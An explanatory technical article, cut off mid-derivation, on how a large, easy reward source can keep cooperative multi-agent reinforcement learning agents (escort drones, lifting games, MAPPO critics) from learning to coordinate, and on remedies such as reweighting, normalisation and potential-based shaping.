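# Reward-signal imbalance in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

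## Several agents, several rewards and how policy gradients learn from them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment towards a common goal. Designers often build the reward from several parts, one for each thing they want the team to do. Reward-signal imbalance arises when one part is so large, so frequent or so easy to earn that it determines most of what the agents learn, and they do not learn to earn the parts that depend on teamwork.

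Drones that escort a moving target are a convenient case. Eckel and Meeß (2026), in *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones, in teams of three to eight, to stay near the target and to hold a formation. At every step, drone $i$ earns two separately computed rewards:

$$r^{i}_{\text{dist}} = -\tfrac12\big(d(i,\text{target}) + d(c,\text{target})\big), \qquad r^{i}_{\text{form}} = -\tfrac12\big(|\bar d_i - 1| + |d_i^{\max} - 1|\big)$$

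Here $d$ is distance, $c$ is the average position of all the drones, and $\bar d_i$ and $d_i^{\max}$ are the mean and largest distances from drone $i$ to its three nearest neighbours. Both rewards are penalties, so the best possible score is zero. A drone can make the first reward much better just by flying towards the target, but the second depends as much on its neighbours' movements as on its own.

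A reward source is a separately computed part of a reward. A coordination reward, such as the formation term, is a reward source that agents receive only when several of them act in a suitable combination. Eckel and Meeß scale both terms to lie between −1 and 0, average them for each drone, and add up the averages for the team. If a drone hits the ground or another drone, the episode ends and that drone receives a reward of −200 in the smallest team, or −500 in the team of eight.

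### The game and its rewards

The usual formal model of such a task is a partially observable Markov game. It has $n$ agents, a set of states $S$, a transition function $P$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each agent $i$ has a set of actions $A^i$, a set of observations $O^i$, and a reward function $R^i$. The state $s_t$ describes the whole scene at step $t$, but agent $i$ receives only its observation $o^i_t$, which for a drone consists of the relative positions of the target and of other drones. All agents act at once, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state under the joint action $\mathbf a_t = (a^1_t,\dots,a^n_t)$. Each agent then receives a reward $r^i_t = R^i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)$, which can change with the other agents' actions even if its own action stays the same.

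A policy $\pi_\theta(a^i \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action for a given observation. In practice it is a neural network, called the actor, with parameters $\theta$. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, $G_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^l r_{t+l}$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the expected return from the start of the episode, $J(\theta)=\mathbb E[G_0]$.

A team reward is the same for every agent, while an individual reward goes to one agent for its own results. The choice between them can change which behaviour is best. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) illustrate this in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* with two agents that gather resources under a time penalty. With a team reward, the agents do best to divide the resources and finish quickly. With individual rewards, an agent may gain by rushing to the resource nearest its partner, even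 though the whole job then takes longer. Maisonhaute and colleagues reserve "fully cooperative" for the team-reward case. Eckel and Meeß also call a task cooperative when the agents have individual rewards but a joint goal, and that wider sense is needed to cover the drone literature.

Write $r^{i,k}_t$ for what agent $i$ receives from reward source $k$. Crashes aside, the escort team's reward is then a double sum:

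$$r^{\text{team}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} w_k\, r^{i,k}_t$$

with both weights $w_k$ equal to 0.5. The inner sum is a scalarisation, meaning that it combines several rewards into one number by weights. The outer sum pools the agents. Each of the two throws away information about where the reward came from.

### From rewards to a policy update

Policy-gradient methods estimate how $J$ changes with $\theta$ and then move $\theta$ uphill. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate, an average over recorded steps:

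$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded action more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ sets the sign and size of the step along this direction, so actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards affect the actor only through $\hat A_t$. For an agent with partial observation, $o_t$ replaces $s_t$ in the policy.

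The exact advantage is a difference of two expectations. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average conduct in that state. Nobody knows $V^\pi$ in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it by ordinary regression:

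$$L(\phi)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t)-V^{\text{targ}}_t)^2\big]$$

The target $V^{\text{targ}}_t$ is a return estimated from the recorded rewards, and the loss is the critic's squared error.

From the critic's predictions comes the temporal-difference error, which compares what the critic expected before a step with what it expects after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose a drone leaves a state with predicted value −10, receives a reward of −0.3, and arrives in a state with predicted value −9. With $\gamma=0.99$ the error is $-0.3-8.91+10=0.79$, so the step went better than the critic had predicted.

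One step is often too short to judge an action by. Generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the first error, so it has low variance, but any mistake in the critic biases it. At $\lambda=1$ the sum equals the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, which removes the bias from the critic's mistakes but adds the noise of every later step. Values in between trade bias against variance. The 2015 paper treats bias as worse than variance, because more data reduces variance, whereas a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

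The last piece guards against oversized updates. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, reuses each batch of experience for several updates, and the policy can drift far from the one that collected the data. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

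With $\epsilon=0.2$, making a good action more likely stops raising the objective once the action is 20 per cent more likely than before. The minimum keeps the full penalty when a change has made the objective worse. The 2017 paper compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39. The clip limits the policy's response to the combined advantage and has no separate term for each reward source.

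### PPO for a team

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to teams almost unchanged. Their multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses centralised training with decentralised execution. The critic is needed only in training, so it can take the global state as input, while each actor uses its own agent's observation during both training and execution. In environments that didn't provide a global state, they joined all the agents' observations into one. If the critic receives only local input, the method is called independent PPO (IPPO).

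A training round begins with all the agents acting under the current policy. The critic then assigns a value to each recorded state, and generalised advantage estimation turns rewards and values into an advantage $\hat A^{i}_b$ for each agent $i$ at each recorded step $b$. The actor's objective, which Yu, Velu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, write out in full, averages the clipped term over a batch of $B$ steps and all $n$ agents:

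$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(\rho^{i}_b\hat A^{i}_b,\ \text{clip}(\rho^{i}_b,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A^{i}_b\big)+\sigma\,\bar S$$

The last term is a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore, where $\bar S$ is the policy's average entropy. Agents with the same kinds of observation and action usually share one actor and one critic, so every agent's experience trains the same weights. On MMM2, a map in the combat game StarCraft II, the median win rate was 90.6 per cent with shared networks and 13.0 per cent with separate ones.

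When a team shares one reward, the MAPPO code documented in PyTorch's *Multi-Agent Objectives* copies that reward to every agent before computing returns. If the critic also receives the same state for every agent, all $n$ agents get the same raw advantage at each step. In a team of eight drones, one that breaks formation then gets as much credit as the seven that hold it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions caused a shared result. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, and the shared reward reinforces walking away.

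MAPPO still performs well on common benchmarks. On most StarCraft maps, it matched or beat QMix, a leading method from another family, with the same number of samples. The critic's wider input made little difference on most of those maps. It made a larger difference in five-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own. MAPPO averaged 23.04 points there, and IPPO averaged 20.75.

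### Three ways to split a value

MAPPO in this standard form is a single-critic method that learns one value estimate for the summed reward. Multi-critic methods learn several estimates, but the term covers three different designs. They differ in which part of the double sum they leave unsummed.

| Split | Reward that each critic learns to predict | Critics for eight escort drones |
|---|---|---|
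| By reward source | $\sum_i r^{i,k}$, one source over the whole team | 2: distance, formation |
| By agent | $\sum_k w_k r^{i,k}$, all sources for one agent | 8 |
| By group | $\sum_{i\in g}\sum_k w_k r^{i,k}$, all sources for the agents in group $g$ | 2, for two groups of four |

Splitting the value function by reward source keeps the distance and formation rewards separate. The exact total value is still the weighted sum of the separate values, $V=\sum_k w_k V^k$, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Learned estimates satisfy this equation only approximately.

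Splitting by agent is the natural choice when rewards are individual. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019), in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shared reward requires only one critic, whereas agents with private rewards each need their own. Alon and Zhou (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Coordination*, also split by agent. Each of their critics learns from the reward of one drone, and any components of that reward stay mixed together. Their description suggests a split by source, because they write of distinct reward signals and aim to fix training that tends to "favor lucrative signals while neglecting coordination". They also use an unusual actor, a single network that takes the states of all the drones and outputs all their actions, so control remains centralised after training.

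Eckel and Meeß split critics by group. Their "Lead Critic" estimates the value for a group of agents. The local critic, which covers one agent, and the centralised critic, which covers all of them, are its two extremes. They combine two of the splits by updating each drone's actor with its local critic first and then with the wider critic. In the escort task, all these critics still learn from a blend of the distance and formation rewards.

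All three splits concern what a critic predicts. The critic's input is a separate design choice. MADDPG, an earlier actor-critic method, gives each agent its own critic, and each critic also receives information about the other agents.

### Measuring coordination directly

Researchers mostly compare methods by total return, which is computed with the same double sum. In an invented example, one escort team averages −0.2 on distance and −0.6 on formation, while another averages −0.6 on distance and −0.2 on formation. Averaging the two scores gives both teams −0.4 per step, although only the second team flies in formation.

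In a more extreme variant, Eckel and Meeß cut the crash penalty for eight drones from 500 to 320. If one drone dives into the ground on the first step, the episode ends with a team return of roughly −320, or −40 per drone. A drone that flies all 200 steps with an average reward of −0.2 per step also receives −40. HASAC, their baseline with a single centralised critic, quickly converged to crashing.

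Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, measured how often methods with similar returns coordinate differently. In their test environment, agents choose among tasks scattered over a grid. When several choose the same task, the nearest keeps it and the others idle for a step. Of 276 comparisons between two trained methods, 121 had mean returns within 1 per cent of each other. Of those 121, 31 differed at least twofold in the number of duplicated choices and 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling. Cardei and colleagues also retrained three methods with an explicit penalty for agents that lost such conflicts. The conflict rate fell by 22.4, 11.7 and 3.8 per cent, while task return changed by less than 0.4 per cent. Conflicts do little harm in this environment because a built-in rule resolves them and the losing agents idle for only a step. Return would probably reflect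 conflicts more clearly if the agents were drones that crashed when they picked the same spot.

More direct measures are available. Joint-task success is the share of episodes in which the team achieves something that requires all its members. The drone task in *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2025) contains a ready-made criterion: a group earns the task reward only if it reaches the target area, 3 metres in radius, and maintains its formation, for which the tolerance is 1 metre. For formation error, the simulator *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) supplies a usable formula in its formation penalty, which sums the gaps between actual and desired distances over all pairs of drones. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

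$$E_{\text{form}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|d_{ij}-d^{*}_{ij}\big|$$

The division matters when team sizes differ, because three drones form 3 pairs and eight form 28.

Collisions are easy to count, but the count can be misleading. With the full penalty of 500, the eight drones trained with HASAC learned little beyond how to avoid ending the episode, so a collision count alone would make their performance look better than it was. Cardei and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated warehouse with four robots. Robots trained with MAPPO had a lower rate of blocked movements than those trained with IPPO (0.0016 against 0.0227), but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.71 for IPPO.

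## Why a large, easy reward can stop agents from learning to coordinate

A dominant reward, the reward source that determines most of the learning update, can hinder coordination in several ways that require different remedies. Sometimes the expected gradient points away from coordination. In other cases it points toward coordination, but the agents estimate it poorly or stop collecting the experience needed to follow it. A single-step game is enough to show these differences.

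### Lift or collect

Each of $n$ agents chooses either to collect or to lift. An agent that collects adds $r=1$ to the team reward. An agent that lifts adds nothing by itself, but the team receives $R=6$ if all $n$ agents lift. Every agent receives the whole team reward, so no agent can gain by collecting at the team's expense.

Suppose one agent lifts with probability $q$ and each of the others with probability $p$. The expected team reward is

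$$J=(1-q)\,r+(n-1)(1-p)\,r+q\,p^{\,n-1}R$$

and its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=R\,p^{\,n-1}-r$$

The first term is what lifting earns on average, and the second is what the agent gives up by not collecting. A neural-network policy multiplies this gradient by $q(1-q)$, which changes its size but not its sign. The gradient is zero when the partners lift with probability

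$$p^{*}=\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

| Agents | Team reward if all lift | Team reward if all collect | Gradient towards lifting at $p=0.5$ | Threshold $p^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | +2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | −0.625 | 0.64 |

All-lift is the best outcome in every row, yet four agents that start out equally likely to lift or collect learn to collect. As they lift less often, lifting becomes less rewarding, which makes them lift even less. The gradient falls from −0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about −0.62 at $p=0.4$. Training ends with everyone collecting and a team reward of 4. No agent can improve on that by changing only its own action, because a lone lifter forfeits 1, so all-collect is a Nash equilibrium. All-lift is another, and the starting value of $p$ determines which one the team reaches.

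Even a small easy reward can have this effect. Here it is a sixth of the lifting reward, but an agent can earn it alone. To keep the threshold at 0.5 with $n$ agents, the lifting reward $R$ must be $2^{n-1}$ times the easy reward $r$, which is 8 times for four agents and 128 times for eight.

### A good joint action that looks bad

The four-agent case is an instance of relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) uses Wei and Luke's definition, in which agents prefer a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's action in the worse one is a better choice when its partners act arbitrarily. The paper shows analytically that this stops policy-gradient methods from coordinating better in cooperative games with continuous actions.

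Penalties for failed attempts to coordinate make the problem worse. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two agents choose among actions A, B and C. They gain 3 if both pick A, and there is a penalty of 6 if only one does. If the penalty applies to both agents and all other combinations give no reward, A is worse on average than B or C until the partner picks A with probability 2/5. Agents that start by choosing uniformly pick A only a third of the time, so A averages −3 while B and C average −2. Both agents therefore move away from A, even though picking it together gives the highest reward.

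A critic that sees the whole team doesn't solve this problem, at least when critics are accurate and base their values on the agents' histories of observations and actions. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, under these conditions, a centralised critic gives the same expected policy gradient as a local critic, which sees only one agent's history. The centralised critic can learn the exact value of each joint action, but an agent chooses only its own action, so its policy gradient averages those values over its partners' actions. That average is exactly what a local critic would have learned.

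In the four-agent lifting game at $p=0.5$, an accurate centralised critic assigns 6 to the joint lift. But when one agent lifts, its three partners all lift only one time in eight, so lifting earns it 0.75 on average, against 1 for collecting. MAPPO's usual critic is even less informative in this game, because it predicts the value of a state without taking the actions as input. A one-step game has only one state, so the critic outputs a single number, the average reward.

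Lyu and colleagues checked the result on the Climb Game, a standard two-agent test with three actions per agent. The best joint action yields a reward of 11, but an agent that plays its part gets −30 or 0 if its partner chooses a different action. When the partner chooses uniformly at random, the first agent's three actions yield average rewards of −6.3, −7.7 and +3.7, and the action with the positive average belongs to a joint action that yields only 5. Over 50 runs per method, agents with local critics and agents with centralised critics both converged to the reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always reached the reward of 11.

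Some methods avoid the average. In *Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues value each action as if the agent's partners will respond in the best possible way. In the four-agent game this gives 6 for lifting and 4 for collecting, so lifting has the higher value from the start. Optimism causes errors when rewards are random, because a lucky outcome then looks like one the team could repeat. A network that is still poorly trained can also make an outcome look better than expected when the rewards do not justify it. To limit the resulting overestimates, Li and colleagues also let disappointing outcomes lower the estimate, but by less than good outcomes raise it.

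### A small reward lost in a large one

When each of three agents has an even chance of choosing to lift, the true gradient favours lifting. The team can still fail to learn this if it estimates the gradient poorly, and the scale of the rewards strongly affects how accurate the estimate is.

The critic is trained to minimise squared error, so it corrects large errors first. Suppose a state has a return of about 100, nearly all of it from reaching a target, and good coordination adds a bonus of 2. A 5 per cent error in the critic's estimate is an error of 5, or 25 when squared, whereas ignoring the bonus entirely adds a squared error of only 4. Dividing all the returns by 100 doesn't help, because the error becomes 0.05 and the bonus 0.02, which leaves their ratio the same.

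Errors in the critic's predictions can mislead the actor when they differ between the states an action can lead to. An error that is equal in all states cancels when the agent compares actions. Suppose one action brings the drones into formation, with a true future return of 102, and another leaves them scattered, with a return of 100. If the critic underestimates the first return by 5 per cent and gets the second right, it predicts 96.9 and 100, so the better action looks worse by about 3. Setting $\lambda=1$ in generalised advantage estimation keeps this bias out of the actor's update but makes the update noisier.

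Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, found this kind of error in a critic. They trained simulated bidders in repeated auctions, where a bid below the competitor's wins nothing. Near the point where one actor-critic run failed, they compared the critic's predictions with the true values of continuing. The errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of bids on either side of the winning threshold. The evidence comes from one run, and the bidders were not a cooperative team, but a team reward given only when every member lifts has the same sharp threshold.

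Even a perfect critic leaves a second problem of scale. PPO implementations commonly rescale each batch of advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single critic, this happens after the reward sources have been added together. Let the advantage from target distance have a standard deviation of 10 and the advantage from formation keeping a standard deviation of 1, and let the two be independent. Variances of independent quantities add, so the smaller source's share is

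$$\frac{1^2}{10^2+1^2}=\frac{1}{101}\approx 1\%$$

Rescaling divides both sources by $\sqrt{101}\approx 10$. The formation advantage then has a spread of about 0.1, while the combined advantage has a spread of 1. If both sources follow normal distributions, the combined advantage has the same sign as the formation advantage in only 53 per cent of samples. Nearly half the time, training therefore makes an action that improved the formation less likely, because the drone happened to do badly on distance at the same step.

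These wrong updates cancel out over many samples, and the rescaling does not change the direction of the expected gradient. But detecting a given effect on formation through the combined noise takes about 101 times as many samples as detecting it from the formation advantage alone. The figure would be different if the sources were correlated. Per-source normalisation directly addresses the sampling problem by rescaling each source to equal spread before adding them, but it also changes how much each source counts in the objective.

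### When joint successes drop out of the data

Partners also add noise. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) uses a two-agent game to separate this case from relative overgeneralisation. If both agents pick A, each gets 12, and if both pick B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one that picked A gets 0 and the other gets 6. When each agent is equally likely to pick A or B, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so the true gradient points towards both picking A, the best outcome.

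Suppose the agents play four rounds and alternate out of step, one choosing A, B, A, B and the other B, A, B, A. Each tries both actions equally often, as its policy prescribes. But A always earns 0 and B always earns 6, so both agents learn to prefer B. The combinations of actions in the data differ from those the policies would produce on average, which Corrado and Hanna call joint sampling error.

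An easy reward turns up in almost every batch, while a coordination reward is more likely to be missing by chance. If the three agents in the lifting game each lift half the time, they all lift together in one game out of eight on average. About a third of batches of eight games therefore contain no joint lift, and in those batches lifting is never rewarded. Corrado and Hanna address this with a central controller that picks the joint actions during data collection and favours combinations that have appeared too rarely. The method raised the probability of converging to an optimal joint policy by 10 to 20 per cent. It is hardest to apply in large teams, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

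On-policy methods such as PPO face a further difficulty because the policy being trained also produces the training data. Four agents that each lift half the time all lift together in 1 game out of 16, but if each lifts only 10 per cent of the time, that falls to 1 in 10,000. Random exploration works well for a single learner but helps little here. An agent that has stopped choosing to lift but still acts at random in a tenth of its games will lift in 5 per cent of all its games, so four such agents lift together in about 1 game out of 160,000.

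*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how this dependence on the policy's own data affects learning when an objective has several parts. Ray interference occurs only if progress on one part harms another and the agent learns slowly about whatever it does badly.

Their smallest example has a single agent, two situations and two actions. The reward is 1 if the action matches the situation and 0 otherwise. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in each situation. The policy has separate parameters for the two situations, plus one shared parameter that makes the first action more likely in both. That one shared parameter is enough to make the two gradients conflict: the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 everywhere. Write $g_k$ for the product $J_k(1-J_k)$, which is largest when the agent is right half the time and shrinks to zero at either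 extreme. When the agent follows the full gradient, the first probability changes at the rate

$$\dot J_1=g_1\,(2g_1-g_2)$$

and the formula for $J_2$ is the same with the indices swapped.

Suppose the agent starts with $J_1=0.05$ and $J_2=0.3$. The formulas give $\dot J_1\approx-0.005$ and $\dot J_2\approx+0.078$, so the agent gets worse at the first situation while it learns the second, although it trains on both. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. When $J_2$ reaches 1, the harmful term vanishes and $J_1$ can recover, but only slowly, because its rate of improvement at $J_1=0.05$ is about 1/28 of the rate at $J_1=0.5$. The learning curve flattens as if training had finished.

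When Schaul and colleagues simulated such problems from a low starting performance, 20 per cent of the on-policy runs hit a plateau where performance rose at a rate of 0.00001 or less. Runs with more uneven initial performance were more likely to plateau. With eight situations instead of two, the agent typically learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The effect disappeared when either the conflict or the link between skill and experience was removed. Separate networks ended the conflict, and collecting data with a uniformly random policy broke the link.

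Schaul and colleagues studied a single agent, so applying their findings to teams is an inference. It seems reasonable for the escort drones, where one actor network has to learn both to approach the target and to hold formation. Requiring several agents to succeed at once should also make the slow phase slower, because the chance of joint success falls as $p^n$. In the lifting game, however, separate networks would not help, because the two rewards favor different actions and an agent cannot lift and collect at once.

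The two mechanisms also lead to different outcomes. In Schaul and colleagues' example, the best policy is the only stable end point, so an agent on a plateau eventually leaves it. In the lifting game, all-collect is itself stable, so four agents that reach it stay there. Plotting each reward source separately helps to tell the two mechanisms apart. If the coordination reward stalls while the distance reward improves, the pattern fits ray interference if the coordination reward later rises, and relative overgeneralisation if it never does, although a very long plateau looks the same as the latter. The plots should show individual runs, since averaging over many runs tends to smooth out the plateaus.

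Agents can also lose a skill they have already learned. In the auction experiments, Kumar and colleagues started their bidders well above the winning threshold, so they got useful experience from the beginning. At one learning rate, all three actor-critic runs improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of the 500 training rounds. An update had pushed most bids below the threshold, and losing bids gave little information about how to get back above it. Limiting the size of each update kept the reward high in all runs of a simpler method without a critic, at every setting tested, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed.

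Whether more data would help is a useful way to sort these causes.

| Cause | What it concerns | Effect of more data per update from the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Relative overgeneralisation | True gradient | None, because the exact gradient already points the wrong way |
| Critic errors larger than the coordination bonus | Scale | Helps as far as it makes the critic more accurate |
| Coordination advantage hidden in the variance of a larger source | Scale | Helps, but the example above needs about 100 times as much |
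| Joint sampling error | Exploration | Helps, and the error vanishes with unlimited data |
| Ray interference | Exploration, combined with conflict in shared parameters | None on the direction of the update, but further training ends the plateau |

### Recycling and hidden gifts

In real training runs, these causes occur together. Lyu and colleagues tested a recycling task in which two robots look for recyclable objects while keeping their batteries charged. A robot can recycle a small object alone, but a large one requires both robots to act at the same moment. Each robot observes only its own battery level, so for large objects to be worth pursuing, it has to estimate from its own history whether its partner has enough charge to help.

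In 20 runs per method, the experiment compared centralised critics that received the joint history of observations, the true state of the environment, or both. No critic led the robots to recycle large objects. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the same trap as in the Climb Game: going to a large object is a poor choice as long as the partner rarely turns up. So the true gradient probably explains much of the failure. But the robots also had to infer something they could not see, and the experiment doesn't show how much that contributed.

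In another task from Lyu and colleagues, two agents push a heavy box that neither can move alone. The coordination reward is 100 for reaching a distant target, and the alternative is 10 for reaching a near one. Despite the tenfold difference, agents with local critics and agents with a centralised critic based on histories both settled for the near target. Agents whose critic used only the true state reached the distant one. Such a critic can give a biased gradient, and here the bias seems to have kept the agents from settling for the smaller reward. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a special case, and the same kind of critic did not help in the recycling task.

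Malenfant and Richards (2025) study a different sort of coordination in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move around a grid, and each has its own locked door. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its door. If both doors are open, each agent receives another 1.0 and the episode ends. There is only one key, so the agent that uses it first has to drop it for the other. An agent sees only the nine squares around its position, and when it finds the key it cannot tell whether someone left it there. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift.

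Agents trained with each of nine methods ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. The methods included MAPPO, its independent version IPPO, QMIX, and a plain actor-critic policy gradient with a separate critic for each agent. All nine used a recurrent network as memory. Each method ran with 10 random seeds, using 32 copies of the environment per seed for 10,000 episodes.

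MAPPO instead learned behavior that is a clear case of reward imbalance. In Malenfant and Richards's supplementary results, its agents learned to pick up the key and open their own doors, and they almost entirely stopped dropping the key. The individual reward is half as large as the collective one, so its size cannot explain the outcome, but it is easier to earn. An agent can earn it alone and receives it immediately. The collective reward comes later, and only if the other agent has already learned to find the key and use it.

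This failure differs from the one in the lifting game, where an agent that lifts gives up a guaranteed reward of 1. Here, an agent gives up nothing by dropping the key after opening its door, so the true gradient cannot favour keeping it. But if the agent drops the key before opening the door, it loses its own reward of 0.5. An agent that cannot tell the two situations apart may learn to avoid dropping the key altogether. Malenfant and Richards tested a version of this explanation by giving four of the methods, as input, whether the agent's door was open and whether it held the key, but all four still did worse than random.

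They then gave the agents their own last action as an extra input. Combined with the memory, this let an agent register that it had dropped the key before the collective reward arrived. The plain policy-gradient agents now succeeded far more often than random ones, although results varied widely. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA (which estimates each agent's contribution with a centralised critic) still failed.

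The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independent learning, so it doesn't show that independent learning works better than centralised training on such tasks. Malenfant and Richards report that the PPO-based methods failed even with the action history, including IPPO, which is also independent. They suspect PPO's clipping is the cause but leave the question open. The plain policy-gradient agents also had a higher learning rate than the MAPPO agents, a different network and $\lambda=1$ instead of 0.95. With $\lambda=1$, errors in their critics could not bias the advantage in the way described earlier. COMA is a closer match to the plain policy-gradient agents, with the same learning rate, optimiser and $\lambda$. It failed too, but its training was unstable and its loss turned negative.

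Malenfant and Richards also made the successful agents more reliable by splitting the reward into individual and collective parts and adding a term to the update, computed from the collective part alone. In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, agents with this term had the lowest variance in collective success among the versions compared. The term works only if the designer can separate the two rewards in advance, as is possible with the distance and formation rewards of the escort drones.

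## The case for one critic and better reward weights

The simplest response to a dominant reward is to keep MAPPO's single critic and change the reward weights. The two invented escort teams from earlier, one scoring −0.2 on distance and −0.6 on formation and the other the reverse, tie under equal weights. If formation is weighted 0.6 and distance 0.4, the second team wins by −0.36 to −0.44, and swapping the weights reverses the result. The designer has to decide how much distance error to accept for a tidier formation, because a critic's predictions don't settle that. A team trained with the wrong weights will fly badly however accurate its critics are.

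### What weights can and cannot do

Let $J_k$ be the expected return from reward source $k$ alone. Under scalarisation, the gradient is weighted in the same way as the returns:

$$J_w(\theta)=\sum_k w_k J_k(\theta),\qquad \nabla J_w=\sum_k w_k\nabla J_k$$

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

Weights change the expected gradient itself, which a more accurate critic cannot do. In the four-agent lifting game, multiplying the lifting reward by $w$ changes the gradient towards lifting to $6wp^3-1$. This is positive when

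$$w>\frac{1}{6p^3}$$

When each agent lifts half the time, a weight of 1.34 is enough to reverse the drift towards collecting. The required weight rises to about 2.6 when agents lift 40 per cent of the time and about 167 when they lift 10 per cent of the time, so a small correction is enough only if it is made early. The correction is also safe in this game, because all-lift was already the best outcome.

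Reweighting is riskier when the rewards really compete, because a weight sets both what a reward is worth and how large its advantage is relative to the noise from other sources. In the earlier example, the distance advantage had ten times the spread of the formation advantage. Giving formation a weight of 10 equalises the spreads, but it also makes one unit of formation reward worth ten units of distance reward. A designer may want to equalise the spreads without changing what the rewards are worth. Supporters of separate critics propose normalising each source's advantage instead, but this also weights the rewards, and the designer doesn't choose those weights, which drift during training.

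Some compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights. Suppose the drones can learn three policies. One scores −0.1 on distance and −0.9 on formation, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores −0.55 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise has a weighted total of −0.55, while the better of the two extremes always totals at least −0.5. A designer who wants the compromise has to change the form of the objective.

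### What value normalisation repairs

MAPPO already includes one correction for reward scale. Returns can change greatly as a team improves, so the critic has to fit targets whose size keeps shifting. Yu and colleagues keep a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the value targets, train the critic on standardised targets, and convert its output back before computing advantages:

$$\tilde V^{\text{targ}}_t=\frac{V^{\text{targ}}_t-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad V(s)=\sigma\,\tilde V_\phi(s)+\mu$$

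They found that this never hurt training and often improved the final result. It was critical in the Spread task, where agents move to cover landmarks and episode returns range from below −200 to 0.

Value normalisation does not change the ratio between reward sources. The critic's targets contain the summed reward, so normalisation divides every source by the same $\sigma$, and the critic's outputs are converted back to the original units before the actor's update. If the distance and formation returns vary like the advantages in the earlier example, a critic that learned nothing about formation could explain 99 per cent of the variance in its targets, with or without normalisation, and its training loss would look good.

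The single critic is therefore still prone to fail to capture a small reward when a large one is present. Increasing the formation weight raises formation's share of the targets, but it also changes how much formation is worth, as described above.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add a reward for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. A careless version invites exploitation: drones that earn a bonus whenever their formation improves could scatter and regroup forever. Potential-based shaping prevents this by defining a potential $\Phi$, a score for each state, and paying the discounted change in it:

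$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Let $\Phi$ be minus the formation error. If drones reduce the error from 0.8 to 0.5 and then let it grow back, they earn exactly what they would have earned by staying at 0.8 for both steps. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

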